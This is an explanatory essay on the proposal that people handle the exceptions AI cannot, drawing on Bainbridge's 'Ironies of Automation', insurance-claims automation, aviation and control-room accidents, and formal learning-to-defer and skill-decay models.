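# Humans as Exception Handlers for AI, and the Ironies of Automation

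## The proposal that AI handles routine cases and people handle the rest

Automation rarely takes over a whole job at once. Machines usually handle the cases their designers understood well enough to build for, and people handle the rest. Many writers and employers now expect AI to divide work the same way, with AI doing the routine work and people becoming exception handlers, who deal with what it cannot. This proposal addresses two worries, because it gives people something to do once AI can perform most tasks and seems to leave them in control of the decisions that matter.

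Both this proposal and the main objection to it are older than modern AI. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that people who stop doing the routine work lose the abilities they need for the hard cases.

A routine case is one of a kind that the automated system was built, trained or tested to handle. An exception is a case that the system cannot handle correctly, whether or not it detects the problem. A case can be both, if the system fails on a familiar kind of case, or neither, if it handles an unfamiliar kind correctly. Which cases are exceptions also changes whenever the system improves, so the exception handler's work changes too.

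### A claims office

The German insurer Allianz uses this arrangement on a large scale. Its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, published in March 2026, describes the process. A customer uploads a document such as an invoice, and text-recognition software extracts the relevant information. AI models then check fields such as the invoice date and policy number against the policy data. If the system is uncertain, the claim goes to a human expert. In 2025 the software processed 49.7% of the company's German pet insurance claims with no person involved, and Allianz paid simple claims within a few hours. The other half surely included some routine claims, probably including some that the software would have settled correctly but with too little confidence.

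When a machine passes a case to a person because it judges that it should not decide alone, this is called escalation. Engineers have written explicit escalation rules for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which the agent escalates if its probability of success $p$ is below a threshold $\tau$, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. An engineer can list irreversible actions and set a spending limit in advance. The probability is harder, because someone or something has to estimate it for each case, and a mistakenly high estimate can keep the agent from escalating. For example, an invoice might have a valid date and policy number but bill for a dog that the customer sold last year. Because every field matches, the agent does not escalate the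 claim, and nobody sees that it is an exception.

An escalation does not always go to a person. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as an interruption that suspends the agent until a higher authority responds, which may be a person, a more privileged agent or other software. *SHIELDA* (2025), a framework for handling errors in agent workflows, also lists peer agents and backup modules as possible recipients, along with human supervisors. Only a hand-off to a person counts as escalation for the question of human control.

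Takeover is different because a person resumes control of a running process from the automation, often under time pressure. An insurance claim can sit in a queue until someone reads it, but an aircraft keeps flying while the pilot works out what has gone wrong.

The remaining term, degree of automation, means how much of a task the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four classes of function that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Allianz's software does all four for half of the German pet claims. The company's Australian system for spoiled food, Project Nemo, looks more elaborate but had a lower degree of automation at its launch in July 2025. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, seven agents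 divide up the work on claims of up to 500 Australian dollars. Separate agents verify the coverage, check that there was a storm, look for fraud and work out the payment, among other tasks. The last agent writes a summary, and a member of staff makes the payment decision. The process takes under five minutes. Thomas Baach, a manager at Allianz's technology arm, gives the reasoning that "automating the small stuff" frees staff "to focus on the big stuff".

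### The leftover principle

Baach's reasoning has a long history in engineering. The computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider made an early version of the proposal for computers in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He had recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by searching, calculating and plotting graphs. He wanted machines to do that part, while people set the goals, judged the results and handled "the very-low-probability situations". He did not consider this last job a small one, because many unlikely possibilities can add up to a likely one. For example, if 200 kinds of oddity each turn up in one claim in a thousand, and never two in the same claim, then one claim in five is odd.

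Licklider also described a less happy arrangement that already existed in some large computer-centred systems. Their designers had aimed at full automation and fallen short, so the operators were responsible mainly for functions that had proved infeasible to automate. He wrote that these operators were "there more to help than to be helped".

Engineers later named this habit of automating whatever they can and giving people the rest the leftover principle. It is easy to confuse with the compensatory principle, under which designers compare people and machines and give each function to whichever does it better. The usual reference for that comparison is a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, which listed improvisation and judgment as human strengths and speed and repetition as machine strengths. Under the leftover principle, nobody makes the comparison,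 so people get the tasks that machines failed at, whether or not people can do them well.

Nuclear industry guidance sets out a more careful procedure. *Function allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics* (Joe, O'Hara and colleagues, 2015) reproduces a decision matrix from a 1983 handbook that scores each function twice, once for expected machine performance and once for expected human performance. Functions that a machine would do too poorly go to people "by default", which is the leftover principle. But the matrix also covers functions that both would perform unacceptably. Under the handbook, designers should redesign these functions or include them only as a last resort. They should also treat every allocation as a hypothesis and test it, for example by simulation. A claims office that sends its hardest files to people because the software failed on them has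 neither redesigned the work nor tested the allocation.

Thomas Limoncelli, a systems administrator, described a version of this problem in software operations in a magazine column, *Automation Should Be Like Iron Man, Not Ultron*. As automation takes over the easy work, the work left for people gets harder on average, but the people doing it don't get smarter. Taken to its extreme, Limoncelli wrote, this division of work requires "impossibly smart people to do impossibly difficult work". The remaining work also comes up less often, so people get less practice at it.

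Limoncelli's own team had a better experience, though. To automate the repair of machines in a large cloud system, it first wrote five separate tools for staff to use, and later a program that ran them in sequence. When the program couldn't handle a problem, it stopped work on that machine and opened a ticket for a person. Calls to the engineer on duty fell from once or twice a day to less than once a week. Some of the leftover work also became easier. With fewer tasks to think about, the team noticed that its most difficult recovery procedure put customers' data at risk for little benefit, and dropped it. The project shows that leftover work need not get steadily harder, at least where the staff can change the system, but one designer's account of one success cannot establish how often things go this well.

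### Who expects this of AI

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known recent statement of this proposal. In it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that "an increasing percentage of human jobs and tasks" will consist of controlling AI. They compare this change to industrialisation. Most jobs before the Industrial Revolution were manual labour, whereas factory workers today monitor assembly lines, program robots, check quality, respond when equipment breaks down, and do some tasks that machines still cannot. Control, as they use the term, includes handling exceptions but also specifying what the AI should do, which they expect to take a lot of human effort.

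Software engineers have proposed a similar split for their own work. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) assigns routine triage, log analysis and preliminary review to agents, and leaves people to resolve ambiguities, define acceptable consequences and approve what goes live. It also repeats Bainbridge's warning that this can deprive people of the practice they need.

Some people in business don't want humans in this position. Burleigh (2026), in *Top ServiceNow exec on clients delivering ‘life-changing’ results with AI agents*, reports that Paul Fipps, an executive at the business-software company ServiceNow, said some clients "can't rely on humans" to keep their agents in check. Vendors are also trying to use AI on the exceptions themselves. In the back offices of financial firms, "exception" has long meant a transaction that automatic processing fails to complete, and people clear these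 exceptions. Wong (2026), in *Can AI beat exceptions out of the back office?*, argues that AI agents can help with this work if firms first put their own operations in order.

### The safety argument

If people handle everything that AI cannot, it is tempting to conclude that they will keep hold of what matters. Advocates seldom spell this argument out. It seems to need at least these steps:

1. AI will be skilled at routine cases but will remain worse than people at novel ones.
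2. The cases that matter most will mostly be novel.
3. Those cases will reach a person, because the AI escalates them or because someone notices a failure.
4. The person will be able to handle them.
5. The organisations that run AI will keep employing such people and will act on their decisions.
6. Whoever decides the cases that matter most controls the system.

The first five claims are empirical, and each could be true in one industry and false in another. The sixth is mostly about what "control" means.

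Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that people retain decisive advantages on genuinely novel problems, and that human work should therefore move towards specification, verification and oversight. Much of their benchmark evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, and they concede that the human advantage has been shrinking, so an argument for lasting human control should not rely heavily on it. They also list knowing when one is wrong among the things people do better than AI. If AI is weak at this, it will often fail to escalate the cases it gets wrong, and some cases that need a person will not reach one.

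The claim that important cases are mostly novel is doubtful as well. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in real hospitals. The missed patients were the kind the tool was built to identify. Many small errors in routine cases can also do more damage than one spectacular failure, and an exception handler who sees only what the machine passes on will struggle to notice them.

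Bainbridge challenged the assumption that the person will be able to cope. Narayanan and Kapoor expect mainly market forces, supported by regulation, to make organisations keep such people on, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be profitable. That is plausible where errors are visible and the company pays for them, but much less so where the harm falls on someone else or the people cost more than the errors they prevent.

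The claim about control also leaves out the people who write the rules. In the escalation rule above, the person who sets the threshold $\tau$ decides which cases people see. A manager who sets $\tau$ and never opens a file may have more control than a claims handler who reviews a hundred escalated cases a day.

### Four jobs under one name

People who defend or attack "human oversight" often have different jobs in mind. A monitor watches a running process, and must notice when it fails and take over. An approver gives permission for each action before it happens. A recipient of escalations sees only the cases that the machine passes on. An auditor examines a sample of finished cases. Their work makes quite different demands:

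| Role | Attention | Current knowledge | Skill | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor | Continuous, though almost nothing happens | Must know the state of the process at every moment | Must be able to do the task by hand | Seconds or minutes, set by the process |
| Approver | Frequent short checks, most of them alike | Must know the machine's plan and what it has done so far | Must judge a proposed action as an expert would | The machine waits, but the queue grows |
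| Recipient of escalations | Little between cases, since the machine raises the alarm | Can build it from the file, if the file is good | Highest, because the easy cases are gone | Often hours or days |
| Auditor | Planned in advance | Needs records and patterns, with no need to follow live events | Must spot a wrong result that looks normal | Ample, but any harm in the sampled cases is already done |

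An objection to one role may therefore not apply to another. Boredom is a serious problem for someone monitoring the AI but a minor one for an auditor. People who handle escalated cases can lose their skills even if their attention never lapses.

The phrase "human in the loop" hides these differences. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace it to separate traditions that have since merged. The idea of a user who prevents unintended harm came from aviation, and the idea of a person who authorises consequential actions came from the debate over autonomous weapons. In machine learning, people's responses also train the system. Someone using an AI agent today may have to do all of this at once, while also doing their own work. Mitchell and colleagues say such users tend to develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

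Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase more narrowly, for a system in which a person must approve every action. They argue against this because either the person becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor that skips the approvals wins. They prefer auditing, and monitoring that brings people in "when truly needed". That avoids the approver's problem, but a person who steps in only when needed has the monitor's problem. Even careful classifications blur the roles. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) classifies agents by their user's role, and defines an "approver" as someone the agent consults when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or requires permission. This definition includes both people who handle escalations and people who approve actions, though the two need different support.

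Allianz uses "human-in-the-loop" for several of these roles. In November 2025 it applied the term to Project Nemo because a claims professional confirmed every payout, and said that payout decisions were "never automated". Its March 2026 account uses the term for people who monitor AI and can intervene. For the Australian food claims, that account says that potential rejections are escalated to experienced handlers and that dashboards compare the AI's outputs with actual outcomes, but it does not mention a person approving each payment. If this description is complete, Allianz kept the term while the staff went from approving every claim to receiving the difficult ones within a few months.

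## Bainbridge's argument, step by step

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, where operators in a control room keep temperatures, pressures and flows within limits. A few examples come from aircraft cockpits. Such a plant might run itself in normal operation and shut itself down, while people started it up and dealt with anything abnormal. The paper is under five pages and reports no new experiment. It draws on published work in psychology and engineering, including Bainbridge's own earlier research on how process operators think.

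Bainbridge defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected". She argued that a more advanced control system may make the operator's contribution more crucial, whereas many engineers expected automation to make the operator matter less.

That expectation was strong at the time. Investigators found that operator errors had helped cause the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Barry Strauch recalls in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) that managers, designers and regulators then called for systems without human operators.

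### What automation leaves for people

Bainbridge began with designers who consider the operator unreliable and inefficient and try to remove the operator from the system. She thought designers' own mistakes could be a major source of trouble, though people who had collected figures on them were reluctant to publish. Designers also still leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, which is the leftover principle again. She added that these tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and that designers may have given little thought to supporting them.

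The operator usually has to watch the automation and, if it goes wrong, either call someone more experienced or take over. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault.

Suppose an operator has to raise a temperature to a new level. An experienced operator makes a few well-judged adjustments, and the temperature rises smoothly to the target. A novice corrects too hard, and the temperature swings above and below it. Much of the difference lies in knowing how far to turn a control and when, and these refinements fade without use. An expert who has spent years watching a machine do the job may therefore perform like a novice when taking over. They have to wait to see what each adjustment does, and can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own misjudgment. Correcting their mistakes adds to the workload.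 By the time an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong already, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

Diagnosis depends on knowing how the process behaves, because operators use this knowledge to invent strategies for situations they have never met. Bainbridge gave two reasons why people who only mind machines will have too little of it. First, people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Her example was a school subject that readers had passed an exam in and not thought about since. Second, this kind of knowledge develops only when people use it and see how well it works. Classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute, because trainees won't understand much of the theory or remember it.

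This led her to warn about later generations of operators. In 1983, former manual operators monitored the automated plants, and she wrote that there was "some concern" that the plants were "riding on their skills", which nobody could expect later operators to have. If so, an arrangement like this can work well for years while it uses up skills that it doesn't replace.

Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs a current picture of the plant, which is close to what later researchers call situation awareness. In Bainbridge's account, this picture consists less of raw readings than of conclusions, such as what the process will do next and what the operator plans to do about it. It takes time to build, so manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly from automation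 doesn't have that time and has to act on very little information.

Having operators just watch, and call a supervisor if something looks wrong, may not help, because the supervisor may be equally out of practice. Bainbridge also cited vigilance experiments as evidence that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. The system therefore needs an alarm to detect problems. Someone then has to notice if the alarm fails, but operators don't monitor a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them write readings in a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

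Bainbridge considered another irony more serious. The company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working, which she called "an impossible task". A computer with fully specified rules decides faster than a person, takes more into account and applies more exact criteria, so the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, the operator has no sound basis for judging that either.

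Bainbridge ends her diagnosis with morale. Skilled operators know that they can take over if they have to. Without that confidence, the job is "very boring but very responsible", and it gives people no chance to acquire or keep the skills that the responsibility requires. At one automated plant she knew of, the night-shift operators would turn off the automatic control unless a manager was there, which gave them some practice.

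### What she recommended

It is easy to read the paper as a case against automation, but many of its recommendations call for more automation. Bainbridge wanted automatic alarms for rare events, and if necessary "alarms on alarms". Her advice on takeover depended on how quickly a process can fail and how easily it can stop:

| Situation | Recommendation |
| --- | --- |
| Stopping is simple and cheap | The system shuts itself down |
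| The process can wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening | A person can shut it down |
| Failure is faster, but leaves time for a rehearsed response | Operators "buy time" with responses that they practise often on a realistic simulator, and machines take any actions that people have no time for |
| Failure takes a few seconds and comes without warning | A reliable automatic response, whatever it costs |

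Bainbridge's example of a process that can fail within seconds was a pressurised-water nuclear reactor. She thought engineers shouldn't build such a process if they can't make the automatic response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. She did not think a human operator could make such a system safe.

Several of Bainbridge's recommendations concern what the operator can see. Automation can hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". If a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed that the person can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. A company competing on speed has a reason not to design its systems this way.

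Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift to preserve their skills. "If this suggestion is laughable", she wrote, they need simulator practice instead. But nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies. Written procedures can't cover every possibility either, and she found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on the same people "to provide intelligence". Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

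The last part of the paper is about computers that help people who stay in control. Early results were mixed. Ephrath and Young found in 1981 that manual control worked better for a single control loop, but that an autopilot improved performance in a complex cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse, also in 1981, found that pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions but more deeply in aircraft emergencies, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. So automation can sometimes help the person who has to deal with an exception. Bainbridge concluded that resolving the ironies would take "even greater technological ingenuity" than ordinary automation does.

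### Which steps are logical and which are predictions

The point about leftover tasks is nearly true by definition. Whether those tasks make up a badly supported job is an empirical question, and a company that allocated tasks carefully might avoid creating one.

The "final irony" follows from two premises, which one can dispute. The first is that operators keep their skills only through practice, and the second is that in normal work they practise only when the automation fails. If both are true, a system that fails less often gives operators less practice, so they need more training outside normal work.

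The argument about the impossible task is mostly logical too, though I would put its reach more narrowly than the phrase suggests.

Bainbridge's argument implies that an operator can't check a better decision-maker by making the same decision again in real time. The operator may still be able to check the result, which is often much easier. For example, an operator who could never have calculated the right valve settings can still see that a tank is overflowing.

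The monitor's position is awkward when the result isn't so obvious. Suppose a machine gets 1% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, a person gets 5% wrong, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 5.9% of cases, and the machine will be right in roughly five out of six of those. Overriding the machine at every disagreement would raise the error rate from 1% to 5%, and never overriding it would leave the rate at 1%. The disagreements are still worth investigating if someone has time, because they include 95% of the machine's errors.

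The remaining steps predict how fast people's skills fade, how much operators forget, how long they take to build a picture of the system's current state, and how soon their attention lapses. The answers could differ a lot between jobs, and Bainbridge's evidence was uneven. She cited experiments on attention. For manual skill, she cited comparisons between novices and experienced operators, but gave no reference for the crucial claim that experienced operators who stop practising come to resemble novices. Her remark about later generations only reported a concern. These predictions needed testing, regardless of the paper's reputation.

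### Strauch's retrospective

By November 2016, Google Scholar listed 1,800 works that cited "Ironies of Automation", according to Strauch, who worked for the US National Transportation Safety Board. Wiener and Curry's 1980 paper on cockpit automation, which raised several of the same concerns, had 564 citations. Bainbridge had cited no specific accidents, so Strauch compared her predictions with accidents that investigators had examined.

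One of the closest matches involved a cruise ship with 4,454 people on board. The captain and staff captain entered the wrong sea state into the automated navigation system. When the ship began to wander and alarms sounded, they raised the steering limit, which made the problem worse, then handed over to the second mate and left the bridge. Within minutes the turns grew much larger. The second mate, who didn't know about the settings, switched to manual steering and set off growing swings. The ship heeled to 24 degrees, injuring 298 people.

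The swings look just like the oscillation Bainbridge described, and the mate clearly lacked current knowledge of what the system was doing. But Strauch's account doesn't show that the mate had once steered better and lost the skill, so the accident supports Bainbridge's point about current knowledge more than her point about skill decay.

Strauch also proposed new ironies. One is that automation can hide an operator's existing weakness. The captain of a turboprop that crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had twice failed a flight examination before passing it on the second attempt, and usually let the autopilot fly instrument approaches. The autopilot on that aircraft didn't control airspeed, and the captain let the speed fall too low. Another irony is that designers add more functions than operators can master in the training that companies provide.

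Strauch concluded that the ironies remained unresolved, but also reported that accidents had become rarer. The United States commonly had two or three major airline accidents a year when Bainbridge wrote, and far fewer by the 2010s. Both can be true, because better equipment, procedures and training may have prevented many failures while leaving people poorly prepared for the rest. Accident reports can't show how common the problem is, because a successful takeover seldom leads to an investigation. *The ironies of automation… still going strong at 30?* (2012), an earlier review, acknowledges that relying on published cases limits its findings in the same way.

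### Dekker's criticisms

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, accept Bainbridge's ironies and use the idea to criticise their own discipline, which studies how people work with technology. They call a solution ironic when it makes the problem bigger, and argue that training, procedures and design can all be ironic. All three tend to treat variation in how people work as a defect, even though people have to vary what they do because real work never quite matches what designers imagined. For example, when one hospital introduced new monitoring equipment for heart surgery, the anaesthetic teams had to invent an elaborate set-up routine to carry out before each operation so they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure.

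This is a fair warning about remedies that drill people in fixed responses, although Bainbridge had already made part of it in her remark about instructions and intelligence. Hollnagel and Dekker mostly give examples in which variation helped, and they offer little guidance on how to tell in advance when it will do harm. They also point out that Bainbridge never explicitly discussed the substitution principle, the assumption that a machine can replace a person in one task without side effects on the rest of the work. But she came close when she wrote that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

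Dekker had earlier studied how people decide when to step in, which Bainbridge said little about. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods asked four air traffic controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot to work through imagined incidents under proposed rules that would let aircraft choose their own routes and leave controllers to handle only the exceptions. In one incident, an aircraft lost radio contact just after reporting a climb, so nobody knew its altitude or where it would go. The group considered taking control of all the incoming traffic, but one member predicted "a mad scramble". Controlling only the nearest aircraft might have made things worse, and a general warning couldn't tell pilots what the silent aircraft would do. In the end, one controller asked whether they had to do anything.

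Dekker and Woods concluded that exception managers face a double bind. Early on they have too little evidence to justify stepping in, and once they have enough, they may have no time left to help. An automatic alarm doesn't remove the dilemma, because someone still has to choose its threshold, and the alarm will typically sound too early or too late. The threshold $\tau$ in an AI agent's escalation rule has the same problem. The study shows why the decision is hard even for experienced people, but with six participants, static displays and no time limit, it can't show how often controllers would fail.

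### From control rooms to offices

Friedrichsen's series of blog posts, *AI and the ironies of automation*, asks whether Bainbridge's plants can fairly be compared with white-collar work. Part of Bainbridge's argument depends on a fast physical process, which an unpractised operator can cause to oscillate. Insurance claims don't behave this way. The half-hour limit on attention applies to people watching a nearly static display, and matters much less for someone who receives only escalated cases. A handler who can spend an hour reading a file also has time to build a current picture. An automatic stop, the cheapest option in Bainbridge's scheme, is often available in an office because the software can leave a case undecided until a person looks at it, but this works only if the software detects the problem.

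Bainbridge herself wrote that people working without time pressure can be "impressive problem solvers". This is encouraging for the proposal that people handle AI's exceptions, but office work can create time pressure through volume. A handler with a hundred escalated cases in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) describes stock traders who moved from executing trades to monitoring automated ones. They couldn't follow the trades in real time, so they watched at a more abstract level and missed more of them. AI agents can create the same problem by acting faster than people can review their actions.

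Having time is not always enough either. When an oil pipeline ruptured in Michigan in 2010, alarms went off in the control centre in Canada. Strauch recounts that the operators blamed a gap in the flow inside the pipe and stuck to that explanation for more than 17 hours. They restarted the pumps twice, which forced more oil out of the break, and the supervisors they called in made the same mistake.

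Bainbridge's points about knowledge apply to office work better than her points about speed. Simkute and colleagues cite programmers who had trouble finding errors in AI-generated code because they understood it less well than code they had written. Those programmers used early tools, and AI now writes much better code, but a reviewer still has to reconstruct reasoning that an author would already know. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers who oversee coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct if it passes its tests. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) applies Bainbridge's ironies to user interface design, and *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) argues that AI adds new ones because it takes over cognitive tasks.

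The "final irony" may be weaker in an office, however. A plant needs an operator on every shift, however rarely anything goes wrong, whereas an insurer can pool its exceptions. If software processes 10,000 claims a day and escalates 1% of them, the hundred escalated claims can keep a small team busy with difficult cases. Bainbridge similarly noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience during normal work. Pooling doesn't solve the problem of later generations, though, because the team's members probably learned their judgement on the ordinary claims that the software now handles.

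## Formal models of dividing cases between machine and human

Bainbridge made her argument mostly in words, but computer scientists and economists have modeled the same division of work mathematically. Computer scientists ask when a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, should pass a case to somebody else. Economists ask how a firm should split problems between people who know a little and people who know a lot. These models can't predict how fast an employer's staff will lose their skills, but they can show the consequences of such a loss.

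### When a machine should pass a case on

The oldest rule comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out the best policy for a program that may decline to answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and $c$ for declining. The program should decline whenever its chance of being wrong is above $c$. If $c$ is 0.1, it answers only when it is at least 90% sure.

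*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the program's probability estimates contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each category and tests this method on remote-sensing images. An insurer whose software is overconfident about some kinds of claim but not others could therefore do better with a threshold for each kind than with a single threshold $\tau$.

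Chow's rule also ignores who gets the case. Declining costs the same whether the case goes to an expert or a trainee, so the rule is a mathematical version of the leftover principle. A newer approach, learning to defer, replaces the fixed cost with an estimate of how well a particular person would do. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the approach its standard form. Let $x$ be what the machine knows about a case, such as the fields of an insurance claim. The machine should defer when

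$$
\mathbb{E}[\text{machine's loss} \mid x] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\text{human's loss} \mid x] + c(x).
$$

The expected loss is the average cost of the errors that the machine or the person would make on cases like this one. The last term, $c(x)$, is the cost of asking, which includes the person's time and any delay. For example, suppose every error costs 1, the machine has a 12% chance of getting a claim wrong, the person has a 5% chance, and asking costs 0.04. The machine's total is 0.12 and the person's is 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09, so the claim should go to the person. If asking is free, the machine should defer whenever the person is at least as likely as the machine to be right.

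Formal models for dividing cases apply the compensatory principle one case at a time, comparing the machine with the human handler on each. The machine should keep a case on which its confidence is very low if the handler would do worse, and hand over one on which its confidence is 95% if the handler is certain to get it right and asking takes almost no time or effort. The handler may well have information the machine lacks, because a person can phone the customer.

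Mozannar and Sontag also found a reason to train the machine with a specific person in mind. In their example, a simple classifier faces two groups of cases, and an expert handles the larger group perfectly. If engineers train the classifier alone, it has to fit both groups and does badly on each. If they train it together with the rule for deferring, it can leave the larger group to the expert and become good at the smaller one. The combined system makes fewer errors, but it depends on the expert staying good at cases the machine never properly learned.

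### Workers and problem solvers

The economists' models start from ordinary firms. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, wrote in 1924 that he worked "fairly hard, but on exceptions", because routine details never reached him. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, explained why firms might organise themselves this way. Because it is hard to find out who can solve a given problem, production workers learn to solve the most common ones, and specialised problem solvers deal with the rest.

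Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, added AI to this hierarchy. In their model, each problem has a difficulty between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A worker with knowledge $z$ solves any problem up to difficulty $z$, so $z$ is also the share of problems that the worker can solve alone. For the others, the worker asks a solver, which takes up an amount $h$ of the solver's time whether or not the solver knows the answer. One solver can support $n$ workers, where

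$$
h \times n \times (1 - z) = 1.
$$

Suppose the workers are AI agents that solve 90% of problems, and each request for help takes a person a tenth as long as an agent spends on a problem. One person can then support 100 agents, or 1,000 if the agents improve until they solve 99%. The person is fully occupied in both cases. This pooling effect may weaken Bainbridge's "final irony" in an office.

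The solver's work does get harder, though. If a person can solve 95% of all problems and the AI solves the easiest 50%, the person can solve 90% of the problems it passes on. Once the AI solves the easiest 90%, the person can solve only 50% of what is left. Their error rate on escalated cases has risen from 10% to 50%, although their ability hasn't changed. Limoncelli's complaint about the work that automation leaves behind follows from this arithmetic.

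People become the exception handlers in only some versions of the model. If AI's knowledge is about equal to what the workers had before it arrived, AI displaces people from routine work into problem solving. If its knowledge equals that of the former solvers, the least knowledgeable people take their problems to AI, and some of the former solvers move back to routine work. The most knowledgeable people gain in both cases because they can use AI for routine work.

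Some of these results depend on generous assumptions. Ide and Talamàs assume that human knowledge extends to 1 and the AI's doesn't, so some people always know more than the AI. In their model, an agent that can't solve a problem produces nothing and asks for help, whereas a real one may produce a wrong answer and carry on. The model also ranks every problem on a single scale of difficulty, so a person who knows more than the AI can solve everything it can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this last assumption by giving knowledge two dimensions. Neither the person nor the AI then has to be better overall, and together they can solve some problems neither could solve alone. That seems closer to current AI, but it also means the AI may fail on cases that a person wouldn't find hard or think to check.

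### When skill depends on practice

Most models of both kinds treat human skill as given, so they leave out Bainbridge's main point. Ide and Talamàs fix each person's knowledge at the start, and *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the expert as "a fixed predictor". People can learn in an older hierarchy model, from Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy* (2006). They found that less skilled workers learn relatively less in a hierarchy than they would on their own, presumably because they can pass the hard problems up. But this result is about what people choose to learn, and Bainbridge also worried about people losing skills they already had.

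The omission matters for the deferral rule. If the earlier handler's error rate on a certain kind of claim rises from 5% to 10% after a year with few such claims, the human's side of the inequality becomes 0.14. That is more than the machine's 0.12, so the machine should keep the claim. This is the right decision for that claim, but the handler then sees even fewer claims and may get worse still, and an updated rule would pass on fewer again. The inequality does not include the value of the practice that a case gives the person who handles it.

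Some work from 2026 lets the expert's performance change. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) simulated people who improve during a short warm-up and then tire. In one setting, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70% as the person handles more cases. Their system counts the cases it has passed to the person, and it outperformed deferral methods that ignore fatigue. As in Bainbridge's argument, how much the machine does affects how well the person performs later, but after the warm-up the effect runs the other way, because each case the machine handles spares the person some fatigue. The simulated people start each session fully recovered, so nothing carries over from one day to the next. In practice, people can get tired from too many cases in a day and also get rusty from too few in a year. A system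 that tracks only fatigue could therefore give its experts too little practice.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, allow an expert's accuracy to drift in any pattern. In one experiment, simulated experts sorted images with accuracy that followed the records of three real people. Systems that accounted for the drift got 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points more images right than one that ignored it. However, such a system gets feedback on the expert's accuracy only from the cases it defers. Mou and colleagues note that if it rarely defers, it can't detect when the expert recovers, and by the same logic it can't detect a decline. They suggest occasionally deferring a case to check the expert's accuracy. This would also give the expert some practice, although their model doesn't count that as a benefit. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) also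 deals with experts who change over time.

Economists have come closer to Bainbridge. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model skill as a balance between learning from practice and forgetting through disuse. If a worker could reach skill $\bar S$ with full practice, and uses AI for a share $u$ of the work, skill settles at

$$
\hat S = \bar S(1-u).
$$

In the model, skill falls in proportion to AI use, so an analyst who uses AI half the time ends up at half their potential. That is a harsh assumption, and nobody has shown that it holds. The model's main result is that a manager who knows exactly how much skill the worker will lose may still adopt AI and end up with lower output than before.

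In one of Caosun and Aral's graphed examples, the worker's potential is 1, skill adjusts at a rate of 0.3 a year (if the rates are read as annual), and the manager discounts the future at 10% a year. With a tool of middling strength that helps novices and experts equally, the manager's best choice is to use AI for one eighth of the work. Output jumps by about 11%, then declines as the worker's skill fades. It drops below its original level after about seven years and settles 1.6% below that level. This is still the manager's best choice because the early gains are worth more to them than the later losses. Caosun and Aral call it an "augmentation trap" when the worker ends up worse off than without AI, which can happen when the manager has a shorter horizon than the worker.

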